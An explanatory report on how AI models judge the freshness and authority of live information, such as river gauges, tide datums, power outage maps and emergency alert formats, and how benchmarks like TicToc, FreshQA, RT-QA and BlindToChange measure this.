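TP counts the cases in which people preferred a tool call and the model made one, and FN counts those in which people preferred a call but the model answered directly. TN counts the cases in which people preferred a direct answer and the model gave one, and FP counts those in which people preferred a direct answer but the model called a tool. A model that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first fraction and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. A model that never calls one also scores 50%, as does random guessing.

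Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just over 55%. This is expected, because the three versions of a conversation are identical once the times are removed. Adding the time to the start of every message improved the scores of OpenAI's models and some of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models, but no model scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls with timestamps, even when people thought a call unnecessary. Also stating how much time had passed, so that the models didn't have to subtract, made little difference.

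Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with pauses of similar length. The paper suggests that models may treat the number of messages as a sign of how old the information is. Message count would be a poor measure of age for a flood assistant, since a user can send ten messages in five minutes or one message after five hours.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before deciding whether to look again helped little or not at all. Their reasoning included timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases and words about time in 9% to 16%, depending on the model.

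The researchers added a sentence to the system prompt asking the model to be aware of the elapsed time, but this had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples, such as a soil-moisture reading that is fine after five minutes but too old after four days, substantially helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained five small open models, none larger than 8 billion weights, with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make the response people preferred more probable than the one they rejected. Clear-cut cases counted more than close ones. The researchers trained on 50 scenarios and tested on the other 26, which included the tide gauge and the weather sensor. Scores rose sharply for all five models, so the ability carried over to kinds of information the models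 had not seen in training.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, especially since o3 and o4-mini already responded to good instructions. But a high score on TicToc would not guarantee correct answers about a river, because the test measures agreement with people's sense of how quickly information goes out of date, and its annotators judged conversations without working out a margin or a rate of rise. TicToc treats three hours as a medium pause for a measured tide height, but on the Guadalupe three hours separated a calm river from a record flood. TicToc also leaves out the cases on which people hesitated, which probably include many readings that were almost too old for people to accept or only just too old.

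For river levels and warnings, a developer can avoid relying on this judgment by having the software make a new call every time the user asks. The researchers assume an unnecessary call takes about a second. If the gauge hasn't sent anything since the last question, the call returns the same reading, now older, so the answer still has to include the time of the measurement.

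## What makes a source authoritative and what its numbers mean

A recent reading can still mislead if it comes from a body that isn't responsible for it, or if the model misinterprets the number. A source's authority depends on whether it measures the condition, has a legal duty to warn the public about it, or only repeats what other bodies have published.

A source can be authoritative on one question about a river and not on another. In the invented example, USGS runs the gauge and is the authority on the 14.2 feet it recorded at 9:15. The National Weather Service sets flood stage and decides whether to issue a flood warning. Federal law makes the US Secretary of Commerce responsible for issuing storm warnings, and the Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department, issues them. The local newspaper that printed 11.8 feet the evening before has neither role, so its figure can be no better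 than the reading it copied.

| Condition | Who measures or decides | Who warns | Who repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| River level | Usually USGS | National Weather Service | Newspapers, weather sites, hobby sites |
| Coastal water level | Usually the National Ocean Service, a branch of NOAA | National Weather Service | The same |
| Weather alert | National Weather Service | National Weather Service | Phone apps, broadcasters |
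| Power outage | The electric utility | The utility, if it publishes anything | State and federal outage maps, commercial trackers |

The same page often gives readings and explains what they mean. NOAA's *Skokomish River near Potlatch*, a gauge page for a river in Washington state, lists USGS as the provider of the readings and describes the damage expected at each height. At 17.5 feet, for example, deep, fast water covers Highway 106. On the coast, NOAA's *Washington Channel at SW Waterfront (IN MLLW)* lists the National Ocean Service as the provider, but NOAA's *St. Johns River at Jacksonville (in MHHW)* lists USGS, although the tide reaches that gauge too. An assistant should therefore take the provider from the gauge's own page rather than guess it from the type of water.

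Different questions about the same reading can need different authorities. During a flood in January 2018, the Weather Service's Boston office posted that the harbor was within a few tenths of an inch of its record, and that the National Ocean Service would have to confirm whether the record had fallen (NWS Boston's *Near-Record Coastal Flooding in Boston* (2018)). Someone deciding whether to move a parked car didn't need to wait for that confirmation.

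Sites that repeat official readings can add delay. NOAA's Boston gauge reports every six minutes, but one copy of *Boston Harbor at Boston (IN MLLW) USA-MSS*, a page on the paddling site American Whitewater, showed a reading that was 54 minutes old. WeatherForYou's *Boston Harbor at Boston (IN MLLW)* (2025) gave its "latest observation" as 1.08 feet at 3:48 a.m., while a table further down the page listed 1.39 feet at 4:18. The difference was harmless at low tide, but a model that reads only the top of a page would miss the newer value.

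### Power outages

An electric utility runs the network and tracks its faults, so it usually knows better than anyone else which streets have no power. But outage data is too often fragmented or unavailable, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ODIN Webinar Feb 2026* (2026). The laboratory explains in its answers to common questions that some utilities run detailed maps, others only post on social media, and some share nothing.

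The closest thing to a national official source for power outages in the United States is the Outage Data Initiative Nationwide (ODIN), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs with the Department of Energy. Utilities can choose to send ODIN their outage counts in a standard format. By February 2026, more than 155 utilities in 47 states had joined, with over 47 million customers between them. The laboratory's *About ODIN* puts the number of US utility providers at more than 3,000, so only about 5% take part, though they average around 300,000 customers each.

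Some participants refresh their data whenever their own systems change, and others do so every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The public feed then adds a 15-minute delay. If a utility refreshes every 15 minutes, its count is 15 to 30 minutes old when it reaches the public, not counting any delay from caching. ODIN prefers exact locations but accepts totals for a whole county, which can't show whether the power is out on a particular street. ODIN states that it doesn't replace the utilities' maps.

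State and federal outage data are also limited by what utilities provide. Massachusetts Emergency Management Agency's *Massachusetts Power Outages* is a map that covers four power companies, which send data every 15 to 30 minutes. Its list of providers also includes towns with municipal utilities, so a town with no outages on the map may have no data. The agency disclaims responsibility for errors and downtime. A federal dataset, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *EAGLE-I Power Outage Data 2014*, has counts at 15-minute intervals, but the laboratory collected them from the utilities' public maps, so the dataset can't fill the gap when a utility's map is missing.

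CenterPoint Energy, Houston's electric utility, had an outage map on its website until May 2024, when a windstorm cut power to more than 900,000 customers (KERA News, 2024). The map was still missing when Hurricane Beryl hit in July. CenterPoint's online tracker gave an outage total for its whole area, but people could not look up their own street. Heavy traffic also caused technical problems with the company's outage app (Rogelberg, 2024).

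When the utility's map was unavailable, residents turned to the app of Whataburger, a fast-food chain, whose map of open and closed restaurants gave a rough picture of which neighbourhoods had power. But a closed restaurant might have had power and no staff, and an open one might have been running on a generator. Crowd reports can also mislead, because nobody checks them. They are fast, though, and a neighbour's post can appear within a minute of the lights going out, before the utility has mapped the fault. An assistant can pass such reports on if it calls them unofficial and says when they were made.

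Commercial trackers cover more utilities than ODIN, but they too republish data from others. PowerOutage.us' *United States Power Outage Map* showed 818,437 customers without power one day in November 2026, with the label "updated 3m ago". Like a web page's last-update date, the label doesn't show how old the underlying utility counts were.

A tracker can also process its data incorrectly. In early December, powercut's *Power cut near Loudoun County* described an outage in Virginia as "ongoing for 47 days", with 12,570 customers affected. The site's timeline shows the number falling to one customer several times. By 29 October the utility, Dominion Energy, had dropped the outage from its list at least five times. The tracker had probably combined several separate faults into one. An assistant that repeated the 47-day figure would tell users that homes in Loudoun County had been without power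 since mid-October.

To answer "Is the power out on my mother's street?", an assistant first has to find out which utility serves the address. After Hurricane Beryl, Entergy, a different company from the one serving Houston, had more than 211,000 outages north and east of the city. If the outage map for the mother's utility is down, the assistant can say so, give a third-party tracker's figure as unofficial, and suggest calling the utility.

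### Reading a measured value

Even a number from the right source is ambiguous without its other fields. According to NOAA's *CO-OPS API For Data Retrieval*, the manual for its tide-gauge service, software requesting a water level has to specify a station ID, feet or metres, and a time zone. One time zone option is local standard time without daylight saving, which is an hour behind the clocks in summer. A model that receives only "2.8" and "15:00" needs the options used in the request to interpret them correctly.

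The request must also name a datum, the reference height from which the service measures the water level. NOAA's manual lists eleven. The most common for US coasts is mean lower low water (MLLW), the average height of the lower of each day's two low tides, which NOAA also uses for its nautical charts. Others are mean sea level (MSL) and mean higher high water (MHHW), the average height of the higher of each day's two high tides. Most river gauges also measure from a local zero, so a reading of 14.2 feet at the bridge doesn't mean the river is 14.2 feet deep.

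When a request doesn't specify a datum, another NOAA service uses a default that depends on the product. According to NOAA, the list of a station's ten highest water levels uses MHHW, while the daily flood count uses the station's own zero. Two requests about the same gauge on the same day can therefore return correct heights that differ by many feet.

Live readings are almost always provisional. NOAA checks each month's water levels during the following month and marks each value "p" for preliminary or "v" for verified. NOAA's *Water Level* says that preliminary six-minute data have not gone through quality control. Someone asking about the water now can't wait a month, so the label is no reason to withhold the reading. The label matters more for records. When the tide gauge in Portland, Maine, reached a new high of 14.57 feet in January 2024, the National Weather Service called the value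 preliminary and said it would be reviewed (*New Flood of Record at the Portland Maine Tide Gauge* (2024)). Some old values also carry the label, such as a crest from 1846 that the Jacksonville page still marks "(P)".

NOAA also flags suspicious values. One flag means the reading has stayed flat for too long, as it might if the instrument were stuck. Others mean the level changed too fast or went outside the expected range. A severe storm could set off both of these flags with correct readings, so a model should check other gauges before treating a flagged value as false.

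A gauge that is out of service may send no value, an old value or a code. NOAA's "latest" water level request returns only a reading from the past 18 minutes, so it should not present hours-old data as current. A service without a time limit could have done so after the Hunt gauge failed. Weather Service data often uses −999 for a missing number. WeatherForYou's copy of the Boston page shows a flow of −999 thousand cubic feet per second because nobody measures flow there. A record for the same gauge from Internet of Water, a water-data project, has −999 as the forecast and "no_forecast" as the status, which a model could easily misread as "no flooding forecast".

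### The highest water level in Boston in 2024

*OceanAI* (Chen, Gajbhar and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on the question "What is the maximum water level in Boston in 2024?" One was the paper's own system, also called OceanAI, which fetches data from NOAA. The other three were general assistants. The question is about the past, but getting a live reading from the same gauge takes the same steps.

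| System | Answer | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| OceanAI | 2.79 m above MSL, on 13 January at 17:00 | NOAA data |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.41 ft above MLLW, or 9.64 ft above MSL | 14.41 − 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | 7.11 ft above MSL | 12 − 4.89 |
| Grok 3 | No figure | Sent the user to NOAA's site |

The peak of 14.41 feet above MLLW is right. It appears in WeatherForYou's copy of the Weather Service's list for Boston, and Boston 25 News (2024) reported the same figure at the time, as the fourth highest on record. To convert it, one needs the height of MSL above MLLW at this gauge, station 8443970. NOAA's *Datums Page* (2018) gives 1.585 metres, or 5.20 feet:

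*14.41 ft × 0.3048 = 4.392 m*

*4.392 m − 1.585 m = 2.807 m, or 9.21 ft*

Gemini started from the correct peak and subtracted correctly, but its offset of 4.77 feet was 0.43 feet too small, so its answer of 9.64 feet (2.94 metres) was 0.43 feet too high. NOAA's sheet for the station has no datum 4.77 feet above MLLW, so Gemini may have made up the offset or recalled it from another source.

GPT-4o started from 12 feet, which was 2.41 feet below the true peak. It then subtracted 4.89 feet as the height of MHHW above MSL, but that height isn't used to convert from MLLW. The figure was also wrong, since NOAA's sheet implies 5.07 feet. The result was 2.1 feet too low. Chen and colleagues' caption says that GPT-4o omitted the value, but the answer they quote contains one.

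OceanAI's 2.79 metres was 1.7 centimetres below the calculated peak. The time, exactly 17:00, suggests that it used hourly data. NOAA publishes hourly and six-minute levels separately, and allows requests for a year of hourly data but only a month of six-minute data. A program looking for a year's maximum can therefore make one hourly request instead of twelve six-minute ones, but it will miss any peak that falls between two hours. For a smooth tide, the shortfall is

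*A × (1 − cos(2πt/T))*

where *A* is half the range between high and low water, *T* is the tide's period and *t* is the time between the peak and the nearest hourly reading. At Boston *A* is about 1.45 metres and *T* is about 745 minutes. If the peak falls half an hour from the nearest reading, the worst case, the hourly record is 4.6 centimetres too low. A shortfall of 1.7 centimetres corresponds to about 18 minutes. Hourly data is thus a plausible explanation, although a later correction to the six-minute peak could also have produced a gap this small.

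OceanAI gave the best figure relative to mean sea level, and Gemini gave the exact peak in the datum that Boston's forecasters use. OceanAI's answer also left out the time zone, a flaw that Chen and colleagues don't mention. The high tide came around noon in Boston, which is 17:00 GMT. Stone Living Lab's *Field Observations* records the flood tide at 12 p.m. at Gallops Island, in the same harbor. A Bostonian would read OceanAI's "17:00" as 5 p.m., when the tide was near its lowest.

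The datum matters even more when a user asks whether the city is flooding. The Weather Service's flood stage for Boston is 12.5 feet above MLLW. The table shows that threshold and the January peak converted with the offsets on NOAA's sheet. NAVD88 is a fixed reference that surveyors use for heights on land.

| Datum | Height above MLLW | Peak on 13 January 2024 | Flood stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLW | 0 ft | 14.41 ft | 12.50 ft |
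| MSL | 5.20 ft | 9.21 ft | 7.30 ft |
| NAVD88 | 5.51 ft | 8.90 ft | 6.99 ft |
| MHHW | 10.27 ft | 4.14 ft | 2.23 ft |

A model that compared OceanAI's 2.79 metres (9.15 feet) with the published flood stage of 12.5 feet would wrongly put Boston Harbor more than three feet below flood stage when there was water in the Seaport, the North End and on Morrissey Boulevard. The opposite mistake is possible in Jacksonville, where the Weather Service measures from mean higher high water (MHHW) and minor flooding starts at 1.4 feet. Comparing a reading measured from mean lower low water (MLLW) with that threshold could indicate a flood on an ordinary high tide.

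The offsets apply only to the Boston gauge. The Gallops Island gauge read 8.5 feet above NAVD88, which Boston's offset would convert to about 14.0 feet above MLLW, 0.4 feet below the Boston peak. Some of that difference may be real, and some may come from using Boston's offset elsewhere, since NOAA cautions on its sheet that the relationship between NAVD88 and tidal datums varies by location. MSL on the sheet is the average sea level for 1983 to 2001, which is lower than today's.

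It is safest to fetch the reading and the threshold in the same datum, which avoids the conversion. If the assistant has to convert, it should get the offset from the station's own page, show the official value first and label the converted number as its own calculation. NOAA's terms for its preliminary data forbid users to alter the content and then present it as official.

### Reading an alert

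*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the standards organization OASIS, defines a format that many warning systems use to exchange alerts. Each message has an identifier, a sender, a sending time and two fields that a model has to check before it repeats anything.

A message is a real alert only if its status field is "Actual". "Exercise" is for participants in a drill, "Test" is for technical testing, "System" supports the alert network itself, and "Draft" is not ready to act on. The description in an exercise message may read exactly like a real flood warning, so a model that summarizes only the description could raise a false alarm.

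The message type shows how the message relates to earlier ones. An "Alert" is new, an "Update" replaces the earlier messages it refers to, and a "Cancel" withdraws them. ("Ack" and "Error" tell a sender that a recipient has accepted or rejected a message.) Software therefore has to work out which warning is in force from the whole series of messages. Suppose these messages cover the invented bridge on 5 December:

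| Sent | Status | Type | Refers to | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. (A) | Actual | Alert | None | 8:00 a.m. |
| 7:40 a.m. (B) | Actual | Update | A | 2:00 p.m. |
| 8:05 a.m. (C) | Test | Alert | None | 11:00 a.m. |
| 12:30 p.m. (D) | Actual | Cancel | B | None |

At 9:30 a.m., the warning in force is B. An assistant that fetched only A would find that it expired at 8:00 and might tell the user that the warning was over. At 1:00 p.m., an assistant using a stored copy of B would still report a warning, although D withdrew it at 12:30. An assistant should drop any message that isn't marked "Actual", has been replaced by a later update or cancellation, or has expired, and then check whether the user is inside the warning area.

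The standard makes expiry times optional, and when one is missing, each recipient sets its own policy on how long the message stays in effect. An assistant would do better to check the issuer's current list than to invent a limit. An expiry time applies to the information in the message. A flood, for example, may last longer, in which case the office normally issues an update.

A cancellation doesn't always mean a danger has passed. One of the standard's scenarios is a warning that officials sent by mistake and then cancelled. The standard has a separate response code, "AllClear", for a hazard that has ended. An assistant that reads a cancellation can report that the warning is no longer in force, but it needs the cancellation's text or an all-clear to explain why.

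Other coded fields limit how strongly an answer can describe the danger. The certainty field is "Observed" for an event that has occurred or is under way, "Likely" for a probability above about 50%, and "Possible" for one below that. "Flooding is happening at the bridge" therefore exaggerates an alert marked "Possible". A severity of "Unknown" doesn't mean the hazard is minor.

An alert describes its area in words, and often also as a shape outlined by coordinates. In a flood alert, the words may name a whole county when the shape covers only one valley, so an assistant that matches the user's county may warn people far from the flood. Times include an offset from UTC, so 2:10 a.m. Eastern time on 5 December 2026 is written "2026-12-05T02:10:00-05:00".

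### Where official information runs out

Many small streams have no gauge. If a user asks about a creek behind their house, the nearest gauge may be on a larger river that rises hours later, or upstream of where the rain fell. An assistant can report that gauge's reading with the station's name and distance, but can't present it as the creek's level. Weather Service warnings cover areas rather than gauges, so an alert may be the only official information about the danger from such a creek.

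Agencies also withdraw and move their services. NOAA no longer distributes one of its datasets of projected flood days, and it has asked users of its tide data to switch to new addresses after a move to the cloud. A model that learned the old address in training may keep using it. CenterPoint's map was missing for weeks, including during a hurricane. When the official service is gone, an assistant can name the body responsible, say that its data isn't available, and offer an unofficial figure labeled as such.

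Official bodies can disagree too, even within one agency. NOAA's flood products use two different thresholds for minor flooding, one from the National Ocean Service and one from the Weather Service, so the same high tide can count as a flood under one and not the other. The Ocean Service uses its thresholds to project how many flood days a coast will have, while the Weather Service issues warnings, so someone asking whether to move a car needs the Weather Service's threshold. If two bodies disagree about the present danger itself, an assistant can give both assessments, with their times, and advise the user to act on the more serious one until the disagreement is resolved. It shouldn't average them or silently choose the less serious one.

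Agencies may also use AI to draft or translate their alerts. These alerts are still official because their authority comes from the office that issues them, not from whoever wrote the text. The standard already describes automatic alerts, such as messages that tsunami sensors send without a person. But it has no dedicated field to show that software wrote the text, and a language model can get a road or time wrong in an official warning as easily as in a chat.

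An assistant can catch some of these errors by comparing the text with the coded fields. If the description has 6 p.m. but the expiry field has 2 p.m., or the text names a town outside the mapped area, the assistant should point out the conflict. The format can hold the same alert in several languages, so the assistant can check a doubtful translation against the original. A second AI summary of the same alert doesn't confirm the first, because it may have copied the error. Some alerts include a contact for follow-up and confirmation, which the assistant can give to the user.

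## How well models find current answers on the web

An assistant that searches the web has to find a page with the current answer and read it correctly. It is hard to measure how often models do this for questions about current conditions, because the usual test of factual knowledge, called a benchmark, has a fixed list of questions and an answer key written once. If a key written on the evening of 4 December gave "no" for "Is the river above flood stage?" at the invented bridge, anyone grading with it the next morning would mark the correct answer, "yes", wrong.

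### Answer keys that went out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the answers had become in five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and software then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the present answer to each. By July 2025, the stored answer no longer matched the present one for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, the least affected set, and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One set still listed China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

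An outdated answer key marks up-to-date answers as wrong. This happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the question set.

Some of the mismatch may come from the search software. When people checked a sample of its answers, about 90% agreed with the evidence it had found, and that evidence could itself be wrong. The eight models were also small. But the most important result for web search doesn't depend on the exact percentages. BoolQ supplies a passage of text with each question. Without the passage, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B agreed with present facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key, but with the passage it agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often. The outdated text pulled the model towards the outdated answer, and an old news story about a river could do the same.

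### Asking about recent news

One way around the problem is to keep writing new questions. In *RealTime QA* (2022), Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues began posting about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 chose the right answer 44.9% of the time from memory and 66.5% of the time when it also received articles from a Google search. With passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia it scored 43.9%, no better than from memory. The researchers, using Google, got 96.7% of a sample right.

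Kasai and colleagues also sorted the written answers from the first six weeks into correct answers and types of error. GPT-3 with Google search answered 52% of the questions correctly. For 34%, the search did not return the information needed, and for 13%, GPT-3 misread what the search returned. When the articles did not contain the answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one instead of saying that the answer was missing, so it made stale-knowledge errors even with search.

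FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs*, is a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers people update. Its "fast-changing" questions are those whose answers typically change within a year, such as which film an actor appeared in most recently. That definition covers nine of the twelve classes in RecencyQA. To keep the updating manageable, Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which excludes questions about a river's current level. They warn that some answers may still go out of date between updates.

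A fixed list of questions also becomes easier as newer models learn the answers in training. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested models without internet access on FreshQA and on 200 new questions about events in November and December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 20.5% on the new questions, and GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% and 21.5%. A good score on FreshQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can search, since these models answered most of its questions from memory.

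Some of the remaining 20% or so were good guesses. For example, one question asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, and several models inferred the CIA from the agency's history. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which uses recent and little-known facts, scores without search fell below 2%. Scores with search also dropped sharply, and the ranking of the models changed.

With up to five searches and five page visits per question, the models in Zhang and colleagues' test scored between 11% and 84.5%. Every model searched more often than it opened a page. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and 0.6 page visits, so it mostly answered from snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result. The search software mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's.

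These tests measure whether a model can find out about something new, but not whether it can find the present value of something that keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded questions whose answers might change. Writing fresh questions is also slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues plan to do it every quarter, while updates to *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another set built from recent knowledge, are planned once a year because its makers consider more frequent ones impractical.

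### Code that fetches the right answer

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes RT-QA, a test in which each question comes with Python code instead of a stored answer. The code opens a particular website, finds the relevant part of the page and works out the answer. It runs at the same moment as the model answers the question, so the answer key is as current as the website.

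One question is "Are there any performances at the National Centre for the Performing Arts tomorrow?" The code reads the clock, adds a day, searches the centre's online calendar for links with that date and prints the titles it finds.

An AI agent built on Claude 4.5 wrote most of this code. Given a website, it inspected the page, wrote a question and a program, ran the program and compared the output with a screenshot. It produced a program in 71% of attempts, and human reviewers accepted 96.3% of those. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this cut the human work per question from about four hours to three minutes. During the test, about 5% of the programs stopped working because a website had changed, and a second agent repaired them.

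The researchers count 320 questions, all in Chinese, although their breakdowns by level and by subject both add up to 322. Finance and the economy is the largest of the twelve subjects, with 42 questions, followed by weather and the environment with 40. The three levels differ in how much a model has to work out before it can look up the current answer:

| Level | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
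| 1 | 154 | The average temperature in Beijing over the past three days, not counting today |
| 2 | 109 | The same for the place that hosted the HICOOL 2025 summit |
| 3 | 59 | The same for the place that hosted a 2025 summit with a certain theme |

The models had a search tool that returned ten results and a page reader that returned only the parts of a page relevant to the model's current goal. The system prompt gave the exact time and instructed the model to convert expressions such as "yesterday" to calendar dates before searching. Zhou and colleagues ran eight models every day from 10 to 15 January 2026 and used GPT-5.2 to compare each answer with the program's output.

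| Model | Six-day average | Worst day | Best day | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 46.5% | 43.2% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.2% | 43.1% | 48.4% | 46.9% | 41.9% | 46.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 43.0% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 44.3% | 39.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 36.6% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
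| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.3% | 34.8% | 39.1% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1% | 30.1% | 41.6% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7% | 24.5% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 26.9% | 31.9% |

Even the best model was wrong more often than right. Zhou and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Relying on search snippets without opening the page | 20% |
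| Mistakes about dates, including taking a past date for today | 20% |
| Reading only part of a page | 15% |
| Making up an answer | 15% |
| Choosing a poor source, such as a blog over a government site | 10% |
| Errors of calculation or classification | 10% |

The shares add up to 90%, and the paper does not explain the other 10%. Three of the causes (snippets, partial reading and poor sources) involve how models gather information, and together they account for 45% of the failures.

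Two of the published attempts show how such errors happen. In one, the model was asked on 13 January which NBA basketball team had scored the most points in a game over the past three days. It worked out the three dates correctly but read only the scores that came up in its searches. It answered Orlando, with 128 points, when Charlotte had scored 150.

The other question was about the latest numbers in a Chinese lottery with draws on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Sundays. The model correctly wrote that it was Monday 12 January, but shortly afterwards wrote that 12 January was a Sunday. It concluded that the evening's draw had not yet taken place and gave the numbers from 8 January as the latest, although there had been a draw on 11 January.

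### Whether the explanations hold up

RT-QA's scores are based on a sound idea, but several of the conclusions that Zhou and colleagues draw from them are weaker than they look. Seven of the eight models did worst on level 2, and all eight did better on level 3 than on level 2. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "temporal confusion", in which a level 2 question mentions a past event and the model gets stuck on that event's date instead of returning to the present. Level 3 questions, they say, are so complicated that the models plan more carefully and keep the dates apart.

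To test this, they added an instruction that warned models to put the current time ahead of any past dates they came across. They ran it on 20 January and compared the scores with two earlier days:

| Level | 10 January | 15 January | 20 January, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 39.0% | 44.1% | 37.3% |

They credit the instruction with raising level 2 to 40.4%, above level 3. But level 2 had already reached 40.2% without it on 15 January, the latest comparable day, so the gain was 0.2 points. Level 2 overtook level 3 only because level 3 fell by 6.8 points. Starting the comparison on 10 January also makes the instruction look more effective, because the eight models' average was lower that day than on any of the other five. A fair test would run both prompts on the same questions on the same day.

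The ordinary prompt also already told models to treat the current time as their reference point. The levels don't contain the same underlying questions either, since there are 109 at level 2 and only 59 at level 3. If the 59 happened to come from easier websites, level 3 would score higher for a reason unrelated to planning. Models do sometimes confuse the current date with one in the question. In one published attempt from January 2026, a model looking for exhibitions starting "this month" searched for ones that had started in October 2025, the date of the event in the question. It is less certain how often this happens.

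Zhou and colleagues blame the day-to-day swings on snippets, since a model that doesn't open pages depends on what the search engine happens to show that day. Chance is another candidate. If a model had a 35% chance of getting each of 320 questions right, the standard deviation of its daily score would be

*√(0.35 × 0.65 / 320) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points*

Over six days, the best and worst scores would then typically differ by about 7 points by chance. That is an upper estimate, because some questions are easy enough for models to answer correctly every day. Four of the eight models stayed within 7 points and Claude 4.5 was just outside, so chance is enough to explain their variation. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B varied by about 11 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Changing search results, a website outage or a fault in the test's software could explain that.

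The programs that supply the answer key can also be wrong. The code for the performing arts centre reports no performances whenever it finds no matching link. If the centre changed how it writes dates in its links, the program would return a plausible false answer without an error, and the repair agent would have no reason to examine it. The published output is also inconsistent. The run of 31 October lists no performances for 1 November, but the run labelled 1 November gives "tomorrow" as 1 November and lists three. That "tomorrow" may be a misprint for 2 November. If the program did misread the calendar, though, a model that read it correctly would lose the point.

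GPT-5.2 judged the answers, including its own. In a check on 109 answers, it agreed with human graders on at least 108 in each of three runs. All 109 came from Qwen3-235B, so the check doesn't show how GPT-5.2 grades answers in its own style. Its own answers ranked fourth, which gives no sign of strong favouritism.

The language of the questions probably affects the ranking less than one might expect, since the two best and two worst models all come from Chinese companies. But the Chinese questions mostly lead models to Chinese websites, so the scores may not carry over to an English question about an American river.

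The models also had limited tools and couldn't query a data service or operate a browser, as the programs that produced the answer key did. In one published attempt, the page reader ran into a CAPTCHA, a check that blocks automated visitors. The 46.5% score is therefore for a model using one modest search setup. Results with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own search services show how far a different setup can raise or lower a score.

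### Newer models

All eight models tested in RT-QA now have successors. The closest later test is *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also used code to fetch the answers, but from a professional financial data service. Its questions are also in Chinese and ask for values such as a share's closing price on the latest trading day. With web search but no access to the data service, six models scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5%.

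Newer models are probably better at this, but the difference from RT-QA's 46.5% doesn't show how much they have improved. Wang and colleagues asked only about finance, with one lookup per question. They also made the test harder by dropping types of questions that five models had all answered correctly in a first run.

Wang and colleagues kept the wording of each question fixed and saved each day's answer key, so they could measure how the answers changed. Of 109 questions that had an answer on all three days from 14 to 16 September 2026, the answers to 76 changed at least once. Submitting the previous day's answers would have scored 39% on the second day and 38% on the third, so a score near 40% on such a test could come from yesterday's data. RT-QA's scores would be easier to interpret with the same comparison.

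A model's average score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. Of the 85 questions asked on both 14 and 16 September, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right each day, but 11 of its correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct. It was right on both days for only 46 questions. For someone who checks a river every morning, that number matters more than the average.

Wang and colleagues found that models went wrong because the number they took from a page was not quite what the question asked for, and seldom because they searched too little. The models usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some took 1.247% from a website that collects figures, while the official value was 1.2439%. Asked for the latest trading day of a rarely traded Hong Kong share, models reported the most recent calendar day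 instead of the last day on which someone bought or sold it. A model could make the same mistake with a river gauge that has stopped sending data.

### Requests that don't mention the change

All these tests ask directly for the fact in question, but people often don't. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) contains pairs of questions about the same recent event. In its opening example, Gemini 3.1 Pro finds that a museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027 when asked whether it is open, but recommends the museum without checking when asked for a Normandy itinerary.

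The test uses deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training cutoffs. One direct question is "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" The indirect version asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, and a model fails if it suggests Hoare. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model had named the person every time it answered without search. If the model then left the person out with search on, it had probably found the news.

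At the highest reasoning setting, accuracy on direct questions about deaths was at least 96.5% in nearly all cases. When models used their developers' own search tools, accuracy on indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 points. At the low setting, the gap was 40.5 points. For questions about people who had left office, the gap was 15.0 points at the highest setting and 18.7 at the low setting, perhaps because models treat office-holding as likely to change and so are more likely to check.

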